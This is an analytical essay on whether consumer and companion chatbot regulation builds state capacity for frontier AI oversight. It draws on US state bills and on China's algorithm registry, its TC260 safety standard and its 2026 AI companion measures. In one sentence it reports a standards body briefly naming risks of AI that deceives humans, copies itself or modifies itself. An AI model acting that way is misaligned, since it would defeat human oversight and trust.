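# How Consumer Chatbot Regulation Builds State Capacity for Frontier AI Oversight

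## State capacity and the case for starting with chatbots

Consumer chatbot regulation is the law and enforcement that governs AI systems built to converse with the public. Much of it concerns companion chatbots, which hold ongoing, human-like and emotionally engaging conversations with users. This regulation grew quickly after late 2024, when the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued Character.AI. By August 2026, US state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Frontier oversight is the public supervision of severe risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Those risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. Governments have moved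 more slowly on these risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions it covered, none of which hosts a frontier developer, had no binding provision on general-purpose AI in force.

Chatbot rules may still give governments powers, reporting channels, teams or legal concepts that they can reuse to regulate frontier AI. This reuse is called carry-over. An agency that has learned to demand a chatbot company's safety records might later demand the records of a frontier model. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much carry-over to expect and whether it is wise to count on any.

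### What a state needs in order to regulate AI

Political scientists define "state capacity" as a state's ability to carry out its goals and policies. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman 2021) reduces the many rival definitions to the capacity to raise revenue, to coerce and to administer. Regulating a technology draws mostly on administrative capacity, which they say depends on capable officials, technical competence, record keeping and monitoring. They also distinguish capacity from the decision to use it. A government may be able to inspect an AI company but choose not to, or it may pass a strict law but have nobody to enforce it. The number of chatbot laws is therefore a poor measure of the capacity they build.

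For AI oversight it helps to split state capacity into four components: inspection powers, incident reporting, technical staff and legal concepts.

Inspection powers are the legal authority to demand documents, test a system or enter premises. Without them, a regulator knows little beyond what a company chooses to publish. New AI agencies often lack such powers. Of the 31 purpose-built AI bodies in Schwab and colleagues' sample, only four hold enforcement powers, and one of those is only proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

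Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about specified harms or failures, usually within a deadline. Legislators can create this duty at little cost, but running the reporting system is expensive. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, such a system needs criteria broad enough to catch unforeseen risks without overwhelming the people who assess reports, and a lasting commitment of money and staff to investigate those reports. As a comparison, the report cites CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, whose estimated cost of handling mandatory cyber-incident reports over ten years is billions of dollars. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for sharing information about AI incidents and near misses in only about a quarter of them, compared with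 more than 40 percent for transparency reporting.

Technical staff are the people who can test a model themselves, or at least judge the quality of a company's own tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where the people who know most about evaluating models often have no regulatory authority, and the people with authority cannot evaluate a frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that American states are taking on AI laws without the expertise that federal agencies and large private employers usually have.

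Legal concepts are the definitions and standards that a regulator or judge can apply to an actual case, such as what counts as a companion chatbot or what care a provider owes its users. Chatbot regulation and frontier AI oversight both have too few of them. *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots*, by Fathom, a group that promotes independent testing of AI, finds no legal framework for a product designed to maximize emotional attachment and no agreed way to measure emotional dependence. In frontier AI oversight, 58 percent of the instruments that Schwab and colleagues mapped impose provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it.

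### The chatbot and the model beneath it

A chatbot is a finished product, and the model is a part inside it. Under recital 97 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), a model becomes an AI system only when combined with further components, such as a user interface. The company that runs a companion chatbot typically adds a persona and some memory of past conversations, and perhaps an age check and filters. The same model may also write software for a bank.

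The same company often supplies both consumer chatbots and frontier models. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* says the company treats both as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for severe risks. The document also covers tests of how the models handle mental health. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT may therefore be talking to a model that OpenAI treats as possibly able to help people build weapons.

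The overlap between companion companies and frontier developers is only partial, though. Fathom counts 337 active companion apps, and only a handful of companies train frontier models, so most of the apps must come from other companies. A 2025 inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, targeted seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which train their own large models, and Snap, which is mainly a consumer platform. A regulator who gets to know companion companies will therefore learn about some frontier developers, along with many firms that matter little for frontier risk.

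Access to a company also does not by itself give regulators insight into its model. Schwab and colleagues point out that training fixes a model's capabilities, every product built on the model inherits them, and no single application reveals them all. An inspector could read a million companion chatbot conversations without learning whether the model can help design a pathogen. Some harms to children, however, originate in the model. Whether it can generate sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, regardless of which app uses it, so a child-protection rule aimed at that harm has to reach the developer.

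### The argument for carry-over

*Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, is the fullest public statement of the optimistic view. It starts with the broad public support for child safety. Ninety percent of the US public want Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the technology sector, and 78 percent of the UK public want safety checks on AI products before children can use them. Few frontier risks have that kind of public support. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children and media, credits child safety with making safety a topic in AI at all, when the talk had been about winning a race against China.

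Weiss's practical example is a California bill, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, whose original version would have required AI model makers to put their products through a safety audit. Weiss compares this to crash-testing a child's car seat, and thinks the same habit of asking what harm a product does and how to stop it would help against chemical or biological weapons and loss of control.

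Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, prefers that lawmakers regulate how companies build products rather than particular harms, because rules on the process also cover risks that nobody has thought of yet. Flattery and persuasion work on adults too, so Livingstone thinks everyone would benefit.

The case for starting with chatbots is strongest as a claim about institutions. If a statute requires developers to test a chatbot before children use it and give the results to an agency, that agency has a reason to hire testers, a legal right to see results and a standard form for them. Adding cyberattacks to the required tests would then take only an amendment, whereas a separate frontier regime would have to build an agency from scratch. Something similar has happened elsewhere. Financial supervisors already had powers over banks and a working channel for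 incident reports, and Schwab and colleagues found that four financial-sector instruments contained 15 of the 55 provisions in their sample that were soft law backed by an enforcer. Matt Sheehan, a scholar of Chinese AI policy, has argued that China's early algorithm rules served as scaffolding for later ones.

Whether chatbot regulation builds state capacity depends on the duties lawmakers write. According to Ambrose, many chatbot bills borrow methods from social media regulation, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. A company can install an age check without any official examining a model. Weiss's own example is not encouraging. The legislature passed what Weiss calls a "watered-down" version of the bill, and Newsom vetoed even that, saying it could unintentionally bar minors from chatbots altogether.

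The argument also assumes that skills transfer, and they probably transfer only in part. OpenAI measures its models on mental health at their lowest reasoning settings, because most people use them that way. Someone checking whether a model could help build a biological weapon would want to test it at full strength, and would need to know some microbiology. Methods of adversarial testing and secure handling of company data should carry over better than knowledge of a particular harm.

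Schwab and colleagues observe that a borrowed reporting duty seems to keep its original trigger. A rule written for fraud applies when there is fraud, so a model failure that causes no fraud, data breach or outage may not have to be reported. Likewise, a reporting duty written for self-harm would not cover a chatbot that helped someone break into a hospital's network.

### The arguments against narrow rules

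Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, thinks the momentum behind child safety is real and that narrow rules would waste it. Leicht wrote *AI & Child Safety* after a teenager's suicide, allegedly with help from ChatGPT, had put the issue at the center of AI politics. Leicht's first complaint is that children lie about their age or talk their parents into an adult account, and that restrictions on mainstream services push users toward worse ones. Dean Ball's *On AI and Children*, published in Hyperdimensional, similarly argues that strict rules will drive minors to openly downloadable models on foreign websites, where neither parents nor regulators can see them.

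Leicht's other complaints are political. A weak rule lets developers shift blame, because they can respond to any new tragedy by suggesting that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school got around it. This gives developers an incentive to favor narrow fixes, which relieve the pressure on them while the larger problem of how persuasive machines should treat the people who rely on them is neglected. Leicht would use the moment to debate that larger problem, and leans toward a system in which legislators set safety goals and licensed private organizations decide how to meet them.

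This holds only if political attention is something like a fixed stock that one law can use up. Events in the United States in 2026 give that assumption mixed support. Children's bills multiplied, but interest in frontier rules continued. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan June discussion draft in Congress that proposed critical safety incident reporting for frontier developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on such a bill in September. Both efforts would be hard to explain if the child-safety push had used up lawmakers' appetite for AI legislation.

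But there was a different kind of drawback, which Leicht's essay only partly anticipates. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating a trade, according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on AI replicas of real people and an age-verification mandate, in exchange for a three-year block on state AI regulation. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, had already failed twice in Congress, once by 99 votes to 1 in the Senate. According to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), any serious new attempt would need to include protections for children. The White House was therefore offering popular child-safety measures as part of a deal that could remove state laws on frontier models. Marsha Blackburn, the senator leading the talks, promised that there would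 be no "blanket preemption," according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, so the deal might have blocked fewer state laws than its headline terms suggested.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, raised a different concern with Transformer, "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways." Brundage would prefer federal requirements for transparency and auditing of frontier companies' safety practices, with risks to children covered as one part of them. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* makes a similar complaint in the company's interest, arguing that scattered state laws divert developers' resources from safety and that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

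Separate laws can split expertise among offices too small to test anything. This objection is strongest when a single framework is available. If Congress passes nothing, the alternative to a patchwork of state laws is no rules. State laws that all require the same test report would also be less fragmented than a patchwork of age checks, because companies could prepare the report once and several regulators could read it.

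### Four tests for carry-over

Laws that resemble each other do not prove carry-over, since two drafters can reach for the same idea independently. Four questions help to tell reuse from resemblance:

- Does the same public body handle both chatbots and frontier models?
- Does it act under the same legal power?
- Do the same people do the work, or does the same budget pay for it?
- Do companies fill in the same form, or do officials apply the same legal concept?

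The choice of public body matters because it determines who gains the experience. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) argues that governments should treat companion chatbots the way they treat drugs and medical devices. That might protect children well, but the experience would go to health regulators rather than to the people who watch for cyberattacks. Even if one body handles both, consumer law may let it demand records about children without giving it the right to test a model for anything else, so legal power needs its own question. Budgets and staff lists are usually the hardest evidence to find and the most informative.

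Shared concepts are easy to overrate. The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act would place a "duty of care" on companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and the Senate draft of September 2026 would place one on AI firms. Blackburn, a co-sponsor of the children's bill, had said in June that any legislation must include such language. The concept appears to have spread from child safety to frontier models, but duty of care is an old idea in negligence law, and the drafters may have taken it from there.

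Frontier oversight can also shape chatbot regulation. Fathom wants licensed private testers, called independent verification organizations, to check companion chatbots against goals set by the state. The June discussion draft in Congress would create requirements for such organizations in its frontier rules. If Congress set them up for frontier models first, chatbot regulators would be borrowing from frontier oversight. Brundage's preferred framework also works in this direction, adding child safety to a system designed for larger risks.

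Narrow rules can also leave a state with less capacity for frontier work than it had before. Few officials anywhere can test a model, and hundreds of companion apps can fill all their time. When children are injured, parents, reporters and legislators press an agency to act. A model that might help with a cyberattack next year creates little such pressure, so an agency with six capable testers will tend to assign them to companion apps.

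## China's algorithm registry, 2021 to 2025

China has the longest record for studying whether regulatory capacity carries over. Between 2021 and 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead regulator of internet services and AI, issued narrow rules on recommendation algorithms, then synthetic media, then chatbots. Each rule required companies to file information about how their systems work in the same government database, the algorithm registry.

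### From news feeds to chatbots

The registry grew out of a dispute over Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, the company that later made TikTok. Toutiao chose each reader's stories by algorithm, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and should not try to instill values in its users. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, then published hostile articles, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). The CAC could therefore punish an app years before it had a registry, but it knew much less about how the app's algorithm worked.

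In 2019 the CAC had an industry alliance set up a technical committee on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and illegal content. The committee held workshops with platform companies and drafted technical requirements, and officials used it to learn about the technology. The CAC and three other bodies signed the recommendation algorithm regulation on 31 December 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. The regulation imposed content controls, gave users a right to switch recommendations off, and protected delivery workers scheduled by algorithms. It also created the registry for algorithms that can influence public opinion or have "social mobilization capabilities."

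The next rule covered "deep synthesis," the official Chinese term for text, images, audio and video that AI generates or alters. Regulators had begun to worry about deepfakes in 2019, after an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a television clip that went viral. Article 19 of the rule, which officials signed on 25 November 2022, required providers to file as the recommendation rule already prescribed. It also extended the registry from finished products toward the models inside them by covering "technical supporters," companies that supply the underlying technology for someone else's service.

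OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after China issued its deep synthesis rule. The rule already covered most generative AI, but according to Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), CAC officials decided that it had been written for deepfakes and did not address the new concerns about chatbots. In April 2023 they published a draft that would have required providers to ensure that training data and output were "true and accurate," a standard no language model can reliably meet. In July the CAC and six other bodies issued a much less restrictive final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that can sway opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the procedure in the recommendation rule.

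### Who must file

None of the three rules defines the ability to sway opinion or mobilize people. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), a guide to the new duties by two lawyers at the Han Kun firm, takes a definition from a 2018 rule that lists forums, chat rooms, livestreams and similar services. Xie and Zhao recommend reading it broadly, since almost any service open to unspecified users may qualify. A product sold to businesses may qualify if the customer uses it to serve the public, for example as a customer-service bot. A large enough beta test may count as a public launch.

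Article 2 of the measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory could therefore train the most capable model in the country and use it only in-house without having to file with the CAC under these measures. This limit is sensible for chatbots but leaves a serious gap in frontier oversight, because a model can be dangerous before it has any public users.

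### How a company files

Most chatbot providers go through two procedures. The CAC added a "large-model filing" for generative AI while keeping the older algorithm filing, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The article, written under the pseudonym Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024.

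Companies file their algorithms on the registry's website. A company first submits information about itself and, once officials approve that, enters details of the algorithm and the product that uses it. It also uploads a letter of commitment, a description of its internal arrangements for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. From screenshots in the registry's user manual, Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that companies must also name each open-source and self-built dataset they used for training, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. The law gives officials thirty working days to handle a filing, but Xie and Zhao reported that filings took two to three months in practice because companies often had to correct their papers.

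Little of what companies file is made public. Sheehan and Du found that a published entry was usually a single page of short answers. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, described a formula that adds search, discussion and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient." An outsider could have roughly guessed this formula. The regulator does not publish the dataset names and self-assessments it receives. Companies do not hand over their code, though some foreign observers had assumed they did.

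The large-model filing goes much deeper. The Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps:

1. The company reports to the provincial office of the CAC and collects a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, which include a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules its data annotators follow, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions.
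3. It evaluates its own model and sets up test accounts for officials.
4. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model. If the result is unsatisfactory, the company revises its papers or adjusts the model and submits again.
5. The provincial office sends the case to the central CAC, which reviews the papers and the technology a second time.
6. The central CAC issues a filing number, or the company has to start over.

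According to the guide, the company supplies two kinds of test account as part of the package, one with its added moderation rules and one without them. An official using the second kind sees something closer to the model's own behavior, which a frontier evaluator would also want to see.

It is less clear how much testing provincial offices do. Some of Bit Wise's sources said the offices run tests themselves, while others said the offices only forward documents. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the tests to third-party agencies. Practice may differ by province.

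Apps that access a filed model through a programming interface go through a lighter process that officials call registration. The local CAC office handles it, and the company does not submit a security assessment report. Filed services and registered apps both appear on public lists. Each entry gives a number, a date, the name of the tool and its owner, the province, and sometimes a short description, according to *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, Trivium China's analysis of the lists. The CAC repeats in its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), that apps already online must also display the name and number of the model they use. This lets an app store, a customer or a journalist check whether a chatbot runs on an approved model.

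Scholars disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. The recommendation rule gives companies ten working days after launch to file, which suggests a simple notification. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many AI firms need only register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's evidence favors Sheehan for public chatbots, since officials get access before launch and can keep a model offline. This practice goes further than its legal basis, however, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had started first and that law might follow. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article in a Chinese university journal, likewise criticizes the original algorithm filing for its disputed legal nature,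 unclear contents and lack of a proper disclosure mechanism.

### The security assessment and its standard

The security assessment in Article 17 is older than the registry. The CAC first required one in 2017 for online news services that adopted new technology. In 2018 the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security extended it to internet services that can sway opinion. A provider had to assess itself when it launched such a service, when its technology or user numbers changed significantly, when illegal content spread on it, or when officials asked in writing. Xie and Zhao noted that when the 2023 measures took effect, there were still no detailed instructions for assessing generative AI.

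A technical committee supplied them. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) on 29 February 2024. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values," discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information or psychological counseling. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, and then pass these tests:

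| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, with keywords and classifiers | 10% of all data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers, by hand, by keyword and by classifier | 1,000 questions for each method | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
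| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last row is there to stop a model from passing by refusing everything. Its required questions touch on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs," so a chatbot that refuses to answer whenever a user mentions politics would fail. If a company does the assessment in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report, which the company submits to the authorities with its filing.

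This was a considerable step for a regulator. Article 17 had told companies to assess themselves, and the standard gave officials numbers to compare. But the tests suit offensive content much better than severe risks. A 90 percent pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable when the answers are rude or politically awkward, but even one answer with working instructions for a nerve agent would be too many. The tests also rely on simple questions and answers. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a second article by Bit Wise, points out that the requirements do not include red teaming, which means deliberately trying to trick a model into misbehaving.

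In one sentence of the document, TC260 tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and AI that people could use to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 set no test for these risks, and it removed the sentence from the draft national standard of May 2024, as Bit Wise observed. The drafters could have begun to turn the chatbot assessment into a frontier assessment, but at least in that draft they moved away from that.

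The committee adopted the national standard on 25 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The standard's introduction, as translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that the standard supports filing and registration. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

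Evidence on the depth of review is mixed. Developers run the prescribed tests themselves, and an anonymous tech worker in Beijing cited by Bit Wise argues that companies can train on forbidden data and conceal it. Yet provincial offices often want better results than the standard requires. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent instead of 95. The authorities also run their own tests. Outsiders don't know exactly what these cover, but Bit Wise's sources all expected them to focus on content.

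### How many services have filed

The CAC publishes its lists in batches, and the totals are easy to misread because each list covers something different. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* distinguishes datasets for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI services. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the official totals for the end of 2025.

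| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 30 | First batch under the recommendation rule | Sheehan and Du |
| June 2023 | 41 | First batch of deep synthesis algorithms | Xie and Zhao |
| August 2024 | 190 | Models that had completed the large-model filing | Bit Wise |
| April 2025 | 3,234 | Deep synthesis entries | Trivium China |
| April 2025 | 505 | Generative AI service entries | Trivium China |
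| End of 2025 | 748 | Generative AI services with a national filing | MLex |
| End of 2025 | 435 | Apps registered locally because they call a filed model | MLex |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | Generative AI services with a national filing | the CAC |
| 31 October 2026 | 955 | Apps registered locally because they call a filed model | the CAC |

Adding the rows would count many products more than once. Baidu's ERNIE chatbot, for instance, has one deep synthesis filing for its consumer app and another for the version it sells to businesses, and Sheehan reports that some companies made more than five filings for a single app. Trivium China's 505 probably combines filed services with registered apps, because the official figures imply 302 filed services and 105 registered apps at the end of 2024.

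The large-model filing handles fewer services, but it is the one that includes testing, and its caseload is now heavy. In September and October 2026 alone, the CAC accepted 133 new services, more than two a day. One offered "human-like interactive" AI, the category that covers companion chatbots and for which China wrote separate rules in 2026.

### Sheehan's scaffolding argument

Sheehan argued in a 2023 paper that these narrow rules together gave regulators reusable tools and know-how. The registry is one such tool. Any ministry can write its standard disclosure form into a new regulation and adjust the contents, which makes each new rule easier to draft. Sheehan calls this "regulatory scaffolding." Officials also learn from dealing with companies. When CAC officials first met ByteDance staff to discuss algorithm filings, the staff reportedly had to use metaphors and simple language. Sheehan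 considers such meetings awkward but probably necessary, because officials get to know the companies, find gaps in their own knowledge, and can then train or hire people to fill them.

Sheehan and Du note that China's early attempts to control the internet and social media also looked clumsy, and that many observers called them futile. But regulators kept learning about the industry and tightened their demands until they had the control they wanted.

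Sheehan cautions that the information in the registry "may or may not prove to be useful to regulators," and that the CAC might lose its lead once regulation moved beyond online content to areas such as frontier research. Sheehan also expected the narrow rules to lead to a comprehensive national AI law, but China has not passed one. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared.

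### How well the argument holds up

Sheehan is plainly right about the legal text. The deep synthesis rule and the generative AI measures both refer providers to the recommendation rule's filing procedure, and the same agency led the drafting each time. Reuse did not obviously make rulemaking faster. The recommendation rule took about four months from draft to signature, the deep synthesis rule ten, and the generative AI measures three. Urgency after ChatGPT may explain the speed of the generative AI measures just as well as reuse does.

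In practice, the reuse was less complete. Bit Wise describes the original algorithm filing as relatively easy and largely a formality, and the authorities set up the large-model filing alongside it for chatbots. The agency, the threshold and a legal basis for demanding documents carried over from 2022, but officials acquired the testing, the question banks and the access to unfiltered models only when they began to regulate chatbots. This supports the idea that a chatbot rule can build capacity. It also suggests that an existing filing process may need so much rebuilding that a regulator ends up with two separate processes.

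There is little evidence about staff, and most of it is indirect. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC struggled to keep up with the number of filings, and reports of outsourced testing suggest the same. It is easier to find people who have stayed involved in AI governance around the CAC than inside it. Shi Lin, a director at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, led the industry alliance's 2019 committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and heads the committee on AI safety and security that the alliance founded in September 2023. The drafters of the TC260 document included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, the model developer Zhipu AI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A Chinese frontier AI regulator could draw on the same people and organizations,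 but it would then depend partly on companies it supervises for expertise.

It is hard to say how often a filing led to action, because the government publishes successes but not failures. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45 percent had registered. The rest had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have wanted to launch them. A company that falls short usually adjusts its model and tries again, so the penalty is a delay that leaves no public record. The clearest visible case of enforcement came from a private company. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. It told developers that they lacked the required permits and referred them to the deep synthesis rule.

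The system's purpose limits what reviewers can learn from it. Sheehan identifies information control as the overriding goal of China's early AI rules, and the tests reflect that goal, since the questions a model must refuse cover only political content and discrimination. Reviewers who have done this work for three years know how to sample a model's answers, how to run a test account and whom to call at each company, but they have had little reason to learn how a model might help someone attack a power grid.

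Political support for strict review also comes and goes. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a policy that swings between control and growth as Chinese leaders reassess the country's technological and economic position. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to optimize the filing process for large models and cut companies' compliance costs. By then, the draft national standard no longer required services built on another company's foundation model to use one on file with the authorities. Some readers had taken that requirement as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama. The CAC had already relaxed its security assessments for data exports that spring, partly because officials could not process all the applications.

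Some of this easing may have helped the CAC. Registration has taken 955 apps out of the queue for full review, which leaves central reviewers more time for the models those apps run on. In 2024 the CAC was also considering whether to sort models by risk and require the thorough filing only for a smaller group. Defining risk by capability would direct reviewers to the most capable models, whereas defining it by political influence would keep them on popular chatbots.

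## China's 2026 rules on AI companions, and their reach to agents and frontier models

The CAC built its filing system mainly to control political content. In 2026 it began using the system to address a different harm, users' emotional dependence on chatbots. On 10 April it issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services (the Measures) jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planner), the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. The Measures took effect on 15 July. "Anthropomorphic interaction" is the official term for what most people would call AI companionship.

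China has restricted minors' video game time for years, and the December 2025 draft of the Measures was reportedly the first attempt to apply that anti-addiction approach to AI (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). The draft also addressed suicide. China had not had a case as widely publicized as the lawsuit against Character.AI, but Chinese policy experts often cited that lawsuit when discussing the risks.

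### What companies must do

The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated all 32 articles of the Measures. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research fall outside the Measures unless they involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that in-house use and research probably fall outside too, because they do not serve the public.

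The strictest rule, Article 14, bans companies from offering any minor a virtual relative, virtual partner or other virtual intimate relationship. For other companion services, children under 14 need a parent's consent. Companies must identify minors and switch them to a minors' mode, in which parents can receive risk alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

The rules also require chatbots to respond to a user's extreme emotion with calming messages that encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly expresses suicidal or self-harm intent, or faces a major financial loss, the company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 therefore requires companies to collect each user's age and a contact person's details at registration.

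Other duties address dependence on the chatbot. Companies may not make replacing social contact or addicting users a goal of the service. They must remind users every two hours of how long they have been chatting, and must stop the service when a user asks to leave. Article 8 also prohibits excessive flattery that fosters dependence and damages a user's real relationships.

### What changed from the draft

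The CAC published its draft of the Measures on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. The newsletter of Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China, concludes in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) that the final version is easier on industry overall but tougher on child protection.

The draft covered any AI that imitated human traits and engaged in emotional interaction, which could have included almost every chatbot. The final version added the word "continuing" and the list of exclusions. The draft also required a human employee to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. Singer and Sheehan report the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user believed was private could make things worse. Officials replaced the takeover with the duty to intervene and call a contact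 person.

The draft would have stopped companies from training models on any user's conversations without separate consent. Singer and Sheehan had identified this provision as especially likely to be softened, since almost all Chinese developers train on such data. The final text requires consent only for conversation data that counts as sensitive personal information. Officials also dropped a ban on imitating the relatives of elderly users, but they tightened the rules for minors. The draft had let a guardian consent to a companion for a child of any age, and the final version removed that option for virtual partners and relatives.

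Two less noticed changes to the draft matter more for frontier oversight. The draft required a company that found a user in serious danger to restrict or stop the service, keep records and report to the authorities. Jia and Long (2025), two lawyers at the Han Kun firm, had pointed out that the effect would depend on how officials interpreted "major safety hazards." The final Article 24 applies when the service itself poses a major safety risk, and it requires only restrictions and record keeping. By dropping the reporting requirement, China decided against creating an incident-reporting channel for companion chatbots. Officials still see how a company handled crises and complaints, but only in its periodic assessment reports.

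The other change is to when safety duties apply. The draft covered the design, operation, upgrading and termination of a service, but the list in the final version starts with deployment. Dropping "design" suggests that the regulator was not seeking a way to start overseeing the development of AI models.

### How officials supervise the companies

Articles 22 to 30 contain the supervisory rules. Some extend the registry and the older security assessment, and others are new to AI regulation.

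| Article | Rule in force since July 2026 | December 2025 draft | Reused or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 23 | The company assesses its service and sends the report to the provincial CAC office | Nearly the same | Self-assessment dates from 2018; the user thresholds and the questions on emotional harm are new |
| 24 | The company restricts or suspends a service with major safety risks and keeps records | Also required a report to the authorities | New, but weaker than the draft |
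| 25 | App stores check an app's assessment and filing | The same | Builds on existing filings |
| 26 | The company files its algorithm, and officials check the filing every year | The same | Reuses the registry and adds the annual check |
| 27 | Provincial offices review assessment reports every year and may inspect a company on site | Required an inspection and audit where officials thought it necessary | New for companion services |
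| 28 | The CAC promotes a "sandbox" platform for testing | The same | New |
| 29 | Officials may summon a company's legal representative or main executive | The same | An old tool of Chinese internet regulators |
| 30 | Fines of up to RMB 200,000 | No fines of its own | New |

A company must do an assessment when it launches a companion service or adds companion features, when new technology significantly changes the service, when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and when it may endanger national security or the public interest. The CAC can add other triggers, and provincial offices can demand an assessment at any time. Latham & Watkins interprets the launch trigger as requiring an assessment before launch. Article 25 has that effect in practice, since an app store that complies with it will refuse an app with no assessment.

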